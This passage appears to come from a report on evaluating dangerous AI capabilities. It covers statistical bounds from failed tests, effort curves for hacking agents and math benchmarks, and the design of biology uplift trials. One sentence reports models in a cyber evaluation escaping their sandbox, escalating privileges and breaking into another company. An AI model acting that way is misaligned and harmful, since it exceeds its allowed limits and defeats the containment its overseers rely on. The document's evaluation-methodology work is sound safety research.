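A cyberattacker may also be able to bypass a step. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a paper on AI agents for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), observes that many practice targets have only one relevant flaw or one narrow path, while real systems usually offer several opportunities. It warns that tests of isolated steps may overestimate how well an agent would do in a realistic operation, because they don't test whether it can explore and plan. But a target with only one path can also lead evaluators to underestimate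 a model, because a model that gets stuck has no other way in.

Models can now complete the long chains of steps in at least some real intrusions. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cyber evaluation escaped from their isolated environment through an unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges, moved across several systems and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The number of steps in a cyberattack is therefore a weak reason to think the strongest models can't complete one, though it may still be a good reason for a smaller model or a better-defended target.

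The multi-step reply works best where a physical step remains difficult. If evaluators believe that producing a biological agent is the obstacle, they can concentrate on that stage. With 60 hours for the route, they could spend all of them on production instead of 12 on each of the five stages. But if an attacker fails at production because materials and laboratories are scarce, the developer's claim depends on those barriers as well as on the model. The developer should state which barriers it is relying on, because an attacker who already has a laboratory won't face all of them.

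## Estimating what more effort would have found

In the earlier example, attackers spent 5,200 hours on a route that evaluators had tested for 60. Evaluators can estimate how much the extra hours would help attackers by working out which success rates their own failed attempts rule out, and by measuring how fast results improve with effort.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose that successes on a route arrive at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The probability that evaluators see none in T hours is e^(−rT). They can reject any rate that would have produced such a long run of failures less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is called the 95% upper limit:

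e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3/T

After 60 hours without a success, the limit is one success every 20 hours. An attacker who works for t hours at the limiting rate succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−3t/T).

If the attacker works as long as the evaluators did, the worst case that fits the data is a 95% chance of success, though the true chance may be zero. So evaluators can follow the matching rule, see no success, and still not have ruled out an attacker who is nearly certain to succeed.

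To bring the worst case down to 5%, evaluators need rt to be no more than 0.051, while rT is 3.

T ÷ t = 3.00 ÷ 0.0513 ≈ 58

The evaluators therefore need about 58 times the attacker's effort. If the attacker spends 5,200 hours, they need about 304,000 hours, or a year's work for 150 people. The 60 hours they spent would limit an attacker's chance of success to 5% only if the attacker stopped after about an hour.

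### Averaging over the possible rates

Evaluators can also average over all possible rates, weighting each by how well it fits the model's failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for programs that control aircraft and industrial plants, to estimate how long a program would keep working after a test without failures. The same mathematics applies to AI evaluations if a dangerous success by the model takes the place of a program failure.

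Their simplest version uses a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible before the test. After T hours without a success, the weight on each rate r is T × e^(−rT). Averaging e^(−rt), the chance of no success in a further t hours, over these weights gives

T/(T + t).

An attacker who matches the evaluators' effort now has a 50% chance of success instead of 95%. An attacker with 5,200 hours still has a 99% chance if the evaluators tested for 60 hours. The table gives the effort evaluators need under each method, as a multiple of the attacker's.

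| Highest acceptable chance that the attacker succeeds | Multiple using the 95% upper limit | Multiple using the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 13 | 4 |
| 10% | 28 | 9 |
| 5% | 58 | 19 |

The problem is even harder in Littlewood and Strigini's own field, where the usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. With a uniform prior, engineers would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance that the next billion hours would also be failure-free.

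Littlewood and Strigini admit that the uniform prior is rather unrealistic. It treats a rate between one and two successes per hour as no less plausible than a rate between zero and one, and does the same for every higher interval of equal width, so it gives very little weight to low rates. Evaluators often have good reasons to expect a low rate, such as a similar model that failed the same test.

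But confidence after a test can come mostly from a strong starting belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants to show that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but tests it for only a thousand. One starting belief that leads to this conclusion already puts the chance at 46%, so the test adds four percentage points. A developer who is confident after a short evaluation should therefore state how confident it was beforehand, and why.

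The developer might point to its record. If a method has worked in all n of its previous uses, and the developer started with no opinion about how reliable it was, the expected chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten correct inability claims in a row would give 11/12, or 92%. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this reasoning requires the new product to be similar to the old ones. A new AI model is usually more capable than its predecessors, and the developer may not know whether its earlier claims were correct, since successful attackers don't always reveal themselves.

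Evaluators can sometimes reach the large multiples by automating the work. Suppose an attacker can run an AI agent for 100 hours. Evaluators need about 5,800 agent-hours to bound that attacker's chance of success at 5%, and fifty agents running nonstop for five days would provide 6,000. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) observes that cheap computing makes very long software tests feasible but makes other doubts more important, such as whether the testing software and the method of judging results are correct. For example, all fifty agents could fail for the full five days because someone misconfigured the practice network.

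### When the rate isn't constant

Both formulas leave out the possibility that the capability is absent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can't help on some route, and that if it can, success takes 200 hours on average. After 60 hours of failed testing, the chance that the capability is absent rises to 57%, and an attacker with 5,200 hours has about a 43% chance of success. After 600 hours of failed testing, the attacker's chance falls to about 5%.

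This is far less testing than 304,000 hours, but it depends on the assumption that success takes 200 hours on average. If the average were 2,000 hours, the attacker would still have a 39% chance of succeeding after the evaluators had failed for 600 hours. A short test can therefore be good evidence that a model lacks a capability that would be easy to elicit, but not one that would be hard to elicit.

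The rate can also change as people work. It may rise as attackers learn how to use the model and pick up techniques that others publish, or fall as they run out of good ideas. Littlewood and Strigini report a clear fall in the failure rate during testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to meet the most frequent faults first and fix them, so the remaining faults take longer to find. Evaluators who start with their most promising ideas should expect a similar decline.

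These changes matter most when the attacker has far more time than the evaluators. In the table, evaluators had a 1% chance of success in the time they spent.

| How expected successes grow with effort | Attacker with 10 times the effort | Attacker with 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| With its square root, as ideas run out | 3% | 10% |
| In proportion to it, at a constant rate | 10% | 63% |
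| With its square, as the attacker learns | 63% | Nearly 100% |

A team that has run out of ideas learns little from this about how another team would do, because attackers with a different background may start out finding flaws much faster than the evaluators were finding them at the end.

Partial successes help because they show where the attempts failed. Suppose evaluators run a five-step attack 200 times and never complete it. At 95% confidence, the success rate for the full attack could be as high as 1.5%. If 40 of the runs reached the last step and failed there, an attacker who could do the first four steps without the model might still succeed on up to 7% of attempts. If only two runs got that far, that upper limit rises to 78%, because the evaluators have barely tested the last step.

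*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing models on tasks at the dangerous level of difficulty and on tasks within a margin of it. If two models fail at the dangerous level, one that solves every task just below it is more worrying than one that solves none. Barnett and Thiergart warned that a model may pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt, so several near misses should also count against a claim of inability, even if no single component succeeded.

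### A cyber agent improved for $36

The growth rate has to come from experiments because the formulas don't supply it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours of computing time on an Nvidia H100 chip, at a total cost of less than $36. The attacker had no expert advice and no stronger model to learn from.

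The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model. Its tasks came from a hacking competition for high-school students, in which players search for a hidden piece of text. Wei and colleagues used 54 tasks to improve the agent and another 36 to test it. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt, with up to 20 rounds of interaction.

The researchers tried five improvements: more attempts, more rounds in each attempt, having the model rewrite its prompt after a failure, fine-tuning it on its own successes, and having it redesign the agent's workflow. Within the budget, performance rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to at least 81%. Rewriting the prompt helped most, and its advantage over plain repetition is evidence that the chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next when the agent learns from its failures.

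More attempts and more rounds both helped, but with diminishing returns, partly because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful runs improved results on the test tasks. Training for longer made the model's answers less varied, which raised its single-attempt score on the development tasks but lowered its score with many attempts.

An evaluator shouldn't simply add 40% to a measured score. The baseline allowed one attempt, but Wei and colleagues' survey of earlier evaluations lists 12 attempts for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Evaluations like those would already have captured part of the gain. A model that starts above 71% can't improve by 40%, and high-school tasks would be easy for today's strongest models.

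Gains from repetition also depend on the target. An attacker can try to break a copied password file as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues found smaller gains when the attacker had only one chance. Hackers usually know at once when they have succeeded, but someone with a hundred candidate biology protocols would have to test them in a laboratory, so generating many attempts probably helps less in biology.

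### Two problems solved, then five

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, provides a more recent comparison on much harder tasks. In September 2026 it published a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematics isn't a dangerous capability in this sense, but the benchmark resembles a search for a new software flaw, because nobody knows beforehand whether a model can succeed, and a computer can verify any success.

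Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets and different agent software. Astra solved five conjectures in total across all its attempts.

A pricing error makes the comparison more informative. Astra's prices weren't public during the test, so Epoch metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. In the same run, Astra disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Epoch excluded that result from the score because it exceeded the limit.

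| Effort by GPT-6 Astra | Conjectures solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| One attempt each, up to $300 | 2 |
| The same attempts, up to about $550 | 3 |
| All attempts, over $220,000 in total | 5 |

Epoch puts the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which seems to count only the first $300 of each attempt. The 65 unsuccessful attempts must have cost more than $35,000. Total spending therefore rose about sixfold, not elevenfold, between the second row and the third, while the number of solutions rose from three to five. Even the first row isn't quite what a true $300 limit would have produced, because the budget display showed that money was left, and Astra may have paced its work accordingly.

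The repeated attempts also show how much a single attempt can miss. Astra solved two of the conjectures in all ten of its attempts at them, another in two of four attempts, and the remaining two in one of three attempts each. If its true success rate on each of the last two was one in three, an evaluator with one attempt at each would have missed both 44% of the time. Astra's six solutions to one conjecture cost between $47 and $271, and a $100 limit would have turned four of them into failures.

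Epoch made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 other conjectures, about three each. After three independent failures on one conjecture, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 63%. The failures are fairly good evidence that Astra can't solve most of the conjectures easily, but weak evidence about any particular one.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cautions that the extra attempts don't count as a benchmark score, because their budgets, software and number of tries varied. For the same reason, the table can't be used to predict what another $220,000 would buy. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Some of that progress may reflect different models or methods, so the 17 shouldn't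 be plotted on Astra's effort curve.

### When a flat curve misleads

If results stop improving as effort increases, evaluators still may not have found the model's limit. Project Naptime, for example, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on part of CyberSecEval 2 from 5% to at least 71%. In the original test, the model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single answer, without writing out any reasoning.

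Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, repeated the original method with more attempts. GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% with one attempt, 12% with ten and 20% with twenty. All its solutions were partial and earned half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at about 50% with more attempts. They got much higher scores by giving the model a code browser, Python, a debugger and an automatic check of its answers, with up to 16 steps per attempt.

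In a second group of tests, on memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% with the simple method whether it had ten attempts or twenty. With the Naptime tools, it scored 51% with ten attempts and 55% with twenty. An evaluator who had plotted only the simple method's scores would have seen a flat line well below what the model could do.

Human hours are a poor measure of elicitation because a small idea can sometimes improve results more than many hours of work. The original prompt for the buffer overflow tests didn't mention that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, went from 26% to as much as 72% with twenty attempts.

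These are old models, and newer ones may gain less from extra tools. Adamczewski and Bloom report that letting their agent delegate work and giving it a library of mathematics papers had made no difference to accuracy on an earlier set of conjectures, compared with a basic agent. So evaluators need to measure the effect of better software rather than assume it will always multiply a score.

### Drawing and extending an effort curve

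To estimate what more effort would achieve, evaluators should plot performance at several levels of effort, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 attempts. They should draw separate curves for the number of attempts, the length of each attempt and the main elicitation methods, because one curve may be flat while another is still rising. On the original memory corruption tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 60% with twenty Naptime attempts. Doubling the number of attempts raised this to 68%, and doubling the steps in each attempt raised it to 76%.

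Evaluators who record the cost and time of each success can draw part of the curve from a single run, as Epoch's $405 solution illustrates. With two independent runs, they can also estimate how much further runs would find. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an older model, GPT-5 Pro, solved six problems in each of two runs and eight in total, so the second run found four of the first run's six, or two-thirds. If each run finds about two-thirds of what the model can solve, the total is about nine, and further runs would add only one more. This estimate is probably too low, because both runs are likely to miss problems that the model solves very rarely.

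Evaluators then need a formula to extend the curve. Wei and colleagues cite research in which the success rate for k attempts roughly follows e^(−a/kᵇ), where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. (Their version of the formula has a sign error, corrected here.) Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of tasks with one attempt and 30% with ten. The formula predicts 53% with a hundred attempts and 84% with ten thousand.

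But this formula always approaches 100%, so it can't reveal a lower limit. A curve that levels off at 32% would fit the same two measurements. The evaluators need more measurements to tell the two curves apart. They should fit both curves without the largest measurement, then check which predicts it better. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a similar procedure for software, since no single reliability model works in every case.

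If the model has never succeeded at a task, evaluators have no curve to extend. They can plot one for somewhat easier tasks, or for how many steps the model completes, but they have to assume that the harder task will follow the same pattern.

Wei and colleagues want evaluators to increase attempts and rounds until results stop improving, and to show that this has happened. A useful report would state, for example, that success stayed at 40% between 30 and 100 attempts, with a particular agent and no fine-tuning. It should also give the number of tasks. On a test with 36 tasks, each task accounts for almost three percentage points, so a curve can look nearly flat even when the model solves one more. That one task may decide whether a claim that the model lacks an ability holds up.

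When a curve flattens, the evaluators should spend some of their remaining time on a different method. They should also check the test itself for errors. Glazunov and Brand found that many of their memory corruption tasks had an unintended easy solution, and when they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 76% to 55%. An error that makes a task impossible would instead produce a flat line at zero. Evaluators can detect this by checking whether a person, or a model given the answer, can complete the task under the same conditions.

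The further the attacker's effort lies beyond the measurements, the more the estimate depends on the choice of curve. In the example with 10% and 30%, the predictions for an attacker who can make ten thousand attempts range from 32% to 84%. Until further measurements rule out one of the curves, the developer should report both figures and check whether its safety margin covers the higher one.

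## Choosing the length and participants of an uplift trial

Effort curves show how much a model's performance improves with more attempts or better software, but many attackers would work alongside the model and improve too. Researchers can measure this with an uplift trial, randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. The result depends on who takes part, what the comparison group may use, how long everyone works and what counts as success. Trials that differed in these choices have produced very different results.

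*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, the largest public one of its kind. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models finished them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

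Models made a large difference in a computer-based trial by the company Scale AI and SecureBio. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology questions and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. (This Zhang is not the author of the six-attribute attacker scheme.) Accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. They report this as 4.16 times as accurate, but the confidence interval around that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of success.

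The two trials' results probably differ partly because people find it harder to learn hands-on work from text than to find answers to questions. Both groups in the laboratory found YouTube more helpful than any single model, which supports this explanation. But the trials also differed in their participants, length and scoring.

Earlier trials were mostly small. In RAND's 2024 study, as Gupta and colleagues describe it, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a model from the summer of 2023 as well. RAND found no significant difference in the plans' viability. OpenAI's study that year also tested written work, not laboratory work. In 2025 Anthropic found notable uplift in trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that some earlier trials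 had only eight to ten participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that was also this small.

| Trial | Participants | Time | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
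| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | About 17% accuracy with models, 5% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | About three days, with a second attempt allowed | OpenAI's o1 | On the first attempt, 3 of 5 succeeded with the model and 1 of 5 without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | One or two days of planning | An unnamed model before release | Material uplift in one of four domains |

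### Who takes part

Researchers who study misuse can't recruit malicious users for uplift trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift trials and found that those studying misuse rely on students, professionals or experts instead, whose motives differ from those of malicious users. In the Scale AI trial, for example, most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers, so they probably tried less hard than an attacker would.

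"Novice" means different things in different trials. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience, and half of their participants came from biological sciences. Los Alamos recruited its own employees, none of whom had worked in a wet laboratory. For the biological part of Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant life science but excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree. They invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants across the study's four domains.

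According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial that recruits only beginners could miss the group with the most uplift. The evidence for this is limited. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of the models, but they could check this on only one task, and nearly all their participants were close to the bottom of the experience scale.

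Novice trials provide very little evidence about experts. A beginner may fail to use a correct answer that an expert would recognise at once, while an expert may not need the answer at all. This gap is serious because some of the inability claims developers still make are about experts. For instance, OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra falls short of its Critical threshold in biology depends partly on how much the model could help an expert. None of the trials in the table compared trained biologists with and without a model.

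Experts' time is expensive, so evaluators are tempted to use substitutes. Paskov and colleagues interviewed one researcher who wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers cost too much. A developer that recruits biology students instead of experts should say so wherever it reports the result.

Evaluators also need to choose participants by their skill with AI. If the attacker profile describes someone who has used AI agents for months, people who have only used a chatbot are poor stand-ins, however much biology they know. Researchers can measure this skill during recruitment and divide experienced users evenly between the groups. Otherwise, one group might do better because its members were better at using models.

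### What the comparison group may use

Hong and colleagues gave their comparison group search engines, textbooks, scientific databases and video. They blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, and let participants read discussion forums but not post questions. Four of the 76 people in this group later admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

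Blocking every model shows how much AI helps compared with having no AI. Someone deciding whether to release a new model may want to know how much it would add to the models attackers can already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial designed to measure this. Novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, which was already available. Experts had identified 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Nobody carried out the plans, so the trial couldn't test whether participants had the manual skill to follow them.

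Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large total increase. Suppose a model has five successors, each making people 1.3 times as successful as the one before. Developers could report a modest uplift each time, but people with the fifth successor would be about 3.7 times (1.3⁵) as successful as people with the original model. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. A trial can avoid it by having two comparison groups, one with a recent model and one with the internet alone.

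Giving all participants the same information can also remove the difference researchers want to measure. On one long virology task in the Scale AI trial, both groups received the published paper that described the key method. The group without models scored 58% and the group with them scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants had only to read the paper instead of searching for the information, although the researchers also accidentally omitted a required part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Evaluators shouldn't provide a paper that an attacker would have to find.

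*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a condition in which the model does the task alone, to show whether people lower its performance. On a molecular biology test in the Scale AI trial, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. An attacker who copied the best model's answers would have scored about twice as high as the trial's participants. On one set of broader academic questions, participants with models scored 28%, higher than the best model's 21% alone.

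### How long the trial lasts

A longer trial gives people more time to learn from the model, but those without it keep learning too. Take a hypothetical trial in which researchers check progress after a week and again after three months:

| Time | Success with the model | Success without it | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 10% | 5% | 2 | 5 percentage points |
| Three months | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 5 percentage points |

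Between one week and three months, the share of people who succeed with the model triples from 10% to 30%, while the uplift ratio falls from 2 to 1.2. If 1,000 people attempted the task, the model would add 50 successes at either date. A developer could make the three-month result sound reassuring by reporting only the ratio, or the one-week result by reporting only the 10% success rate.

Which figure matters depends on the claim. If a developer claims that people with the model can't complete a dangerous task, the 30% matters. If it claims that releasing the model adds little danger, the extra five percentage points matter, along with the number of people likely to try. The ratio is useful when harm is rare, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is a small difference but means five times as many successes. A report should therefore give both groups' success rates at several dates, so that readers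 can calculate the differences and ratios.

The Los Alamos pilot followed roughly the same pattern as the hypothetical. After one attempt, three of five people with the model had succeeded, and one of five without it. After a second attempt, four had succeeded with the model and two without it. The ratio fell from 3 to 2, but the difference was still two people. (The paper gives the final total without the model as three, but it describes only one success at first and one more later.) With five people in each group, chance alone could easily produce these numbers.

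The comparison group doesn't always catch up, even with more time. In the Scale AI trial, scores with models rose over time on most of the tests, while scores without them stayed largely flat. A shorter trial would have underestimated both how well people with models could score and how much the models helped. People without models may have run out of useful things to find, while those with models could keep asking new questions.

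A model may also help people succeed sooner without making many more of them succeed eventually. In the laboratory trial, the group with models completed the cell culture task about six days earlier on average. After eight weeks, 69% of that group had succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without models. If the group without models would catch up given more time, the measured uplift will depend heavily on when the trial ends. The time saved could still matter to an attacker trying to avoid being caught.

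An uplift trial can confuse the effect of a model with the effect of extra time. In Amazon's study, one group revised its plans with the model on the second day, but no group revised its plans without it, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day's work. Gupta and colleagues reduced this problem by counting uplift as material only if people who had the model from the start also did better than people without it. A group that spent the second day revising without the model would have solved it more directly.

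### Spacing, training and warm-up

The laboratory trial involved up to 39 × 4 = 156 hours of work per person. Evaluators could fit those hours into 20 business days by having people work eight hours a day. But participants would then have much less time to wait for cells to grow or results to come back, and fewer chances to retry a slow step that failed. A trial of laboratory work should therefore match the attacker's calendar time as well as their working hours. A planning exercise needs less time between sessions, though people may still think of something better after a night's sleep.

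Even the eight-week trial gave participants less time than some plausible attackers would have. It lasted 58 days, while the median planning time in the terrorism data described earlier was 95 days. Hong and colleagues also prohibited study at home, so participants could work only during sessions, whereas an attacker can also read in the evenings.

Participants need time with a model before their results reflect what a practised user could do. They have to get used to its mistakes, learn how to check its answers and find out which tasks it does well. One researcher, giving an informed opinion rather than a measurement, told Paskov and colleagues that a complete AI novice probably wouldn't show much uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use the tools.

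Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of AI training before the researchers assigned them to groups. It covered how to write prompts, upload images and deal with false answers, without using examples from the study. Four hours may not have been enough. Some people in the group with models barely used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, though much of the work involved judging how something looked. But people who used models more didn't do significantly better at cell culture, so using a model more may not mean learning to use it well.

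The right warm-up depends on the attacker profile. Evaluators imitating an amateur with six months of practice can't fit six months into a trial, but can recruit people who already have that experience. If they train beginners instead, they should use practice tasks that resemble the test tasks but have different answers, and start measuring only when practice performance has stopped improving. None of the trials in the table compared different amounts of warm-up, so evidence about how quickly people improve has to come from other sources, such as records of ordinary users.

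### The costs of a longer trial

The model can change during a long trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a public model began refusing far more requests while the researcher's team was designing its experiment. If that happened partway through a three-month trial, early and late participants would in effect have used different models. Developers can prevent this by keeping one version available until the trial ends.

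The laboratory trial deliberately allowed the models to change during the study, and participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August 2025. This was realistic, since an attacker would also switch to a better model. But it means the result describes a changing set of models, and participants had the newest ones for only the last part of the trial.

Participants also have more opportunities to break the rules. People in the comparison group can use AI at home, and people in different groups can exchange advice. The researchers in the interviews suggested keeping the groups apart, lending out restricted laptops and letting participants admit to cheating without penalty. These precautions make a trial more expensive and less like real life.

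The models tested in an uplift trial are often out of date by the time the results come out. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By September 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and anyone using the trial to judge Astra would have been relying on evidence about models more than a year old.

Short trials are easier to run in time to influence a release. Amazon's study found radiological uplift, so the company added training and filters before it deployed the model. When it tested again, the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. Amazon had time to do this because the participants only wrote plans, over a day or two.

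Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and the results of trials on older models, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worrying. This would save time, but there are too few comparable trials to make the predictions reliable. They could also mislead, because the models in the laboratory trial had done well on biology benchmarks but made little measurable difference to the main outcome. A developer with a new model could more safely run a short trial on it and a long one on its predecessor, and report the results separately.

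### What counts as success

A pass or fail at the end of a difficult task can hide a lot of progress. Hong and colleagues broke four of their laboratory tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. Someone who reaches the last step after eight weeks might finish in the ninth, so an evaluator should be more worried by this pattern than by the final results alone.

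Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into parts that people can attempt separately, even if they failed the previous part. Evaluators can then see where a model helps, and can still measure how a participant does on later parts after an early mistake. In their pilot, experts helped people who were stuck, which let everyone continue but made the final success rates less informative about what a novice could do alone.

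A minimum size for improvements can also hide uplift. In Amazon's study, an improvement had to equal at least 10% of the scale's range. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a rise in the estimated chance of success from 1% to 10% would fall just short, despite being a tenfold increase. For a catastrophic harm, the rule should also set a limit on the ratio of the new chance to the old one.

### How many people a trial needs

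Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

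The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 1.645 to 95% power.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 77 |
| 5% | 10% | 715 |
| 25% | 50% | 91 |
| 25% | 30% | 2,067 |

The laboratory trial, with about 76 people in each group, was nearly large enough to meet this standard for a fivefold increase from 5%, but had only about a tenth of the people needed for a doubling. The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had 110 participants, or 55 in each of two equal groups, which is too few for any row in the table.

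A longer trial doesn't always have more power, so evaluators can't assume that extra time will make up for a small sample. If the extra time raises the success rates from 5% and 10% to 25% and 50%, the trial needs far fewer people. But if the difference stays at five percentage points, as in the hypothetical trial above, it needs nearly three times as many people as the shorter trial.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks proved much harder. On the second day, they had to relax the standard for moving past the introductory exercise because so few people were meeting it. At the success rate they saw without models, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

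The Los Alamos pilot had the opposite problem, because too many people could do the task without the model. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that, ideally, hardly anyone in the comparison group should be able to finish the task. But the group with the model must be able to finish it fairly often, or the trial will have few successes to compare. They doubt that such trials can be large enough for conventional statistics, and prefer detailed observation of how people use the model, which could reveal help that a success rate would miss. For an inability argument, though, the standard proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues is more appropriate, because watching a few people struggle can't show that the model wouldn't help others.

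Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence of uplift should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a p-value below 0.005 for new claims, to avoid false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, and they oppose strict corrections for testing many outcomes at once. In the laboratory trial, among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without (p = 0.025). That result would not meet the 0.005 threshold, but it is a reasonable warning sign for a developer deciding whether to investigate further.

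### Reading a null result

A finding of no significant difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model had no effect. In the laboratory trial, the group with models finished the core tasks at 0.79 times the rate of the other group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That is evidence of a modest benefit, but it doesn't rule out that AI reduced success or increased it substantially.

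An equivalence test can turn a null result into evidence that there is no important uplift. Researchers decide in advance how much uplift would be worrying, then check whether their data rule out an effect that large. The upper end of the laboratory trial's interval is 2.62, so the trial would pass with a limit of fivefold uplift but fail with a limit of twofold. A developer that claims there is no important uplift should therefore state and justify its limit.

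A trial with enough participants can put an upper bound on the average uplift for one kind of person doing one task under stated conditions, but no trial can prove that a model is safe in general.

The laboratory trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so it didn't test whether models could help someone obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. An average can also hide large gains by a few people, who may matter most.

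*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template that makes such limits hard to overlook. The template covers the population, the task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison and the length of the study. For the laboratory trial, the claim would read roughly: among novices near Boston, eight weeks with the leading models of mid-2025 multiplied the rate of finishing three core laboratory tasks by 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone. Applying the result to a newer model, a trained biologist or an attacker with a year to work would require further evidence.

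## Allowing for users who improve with practice

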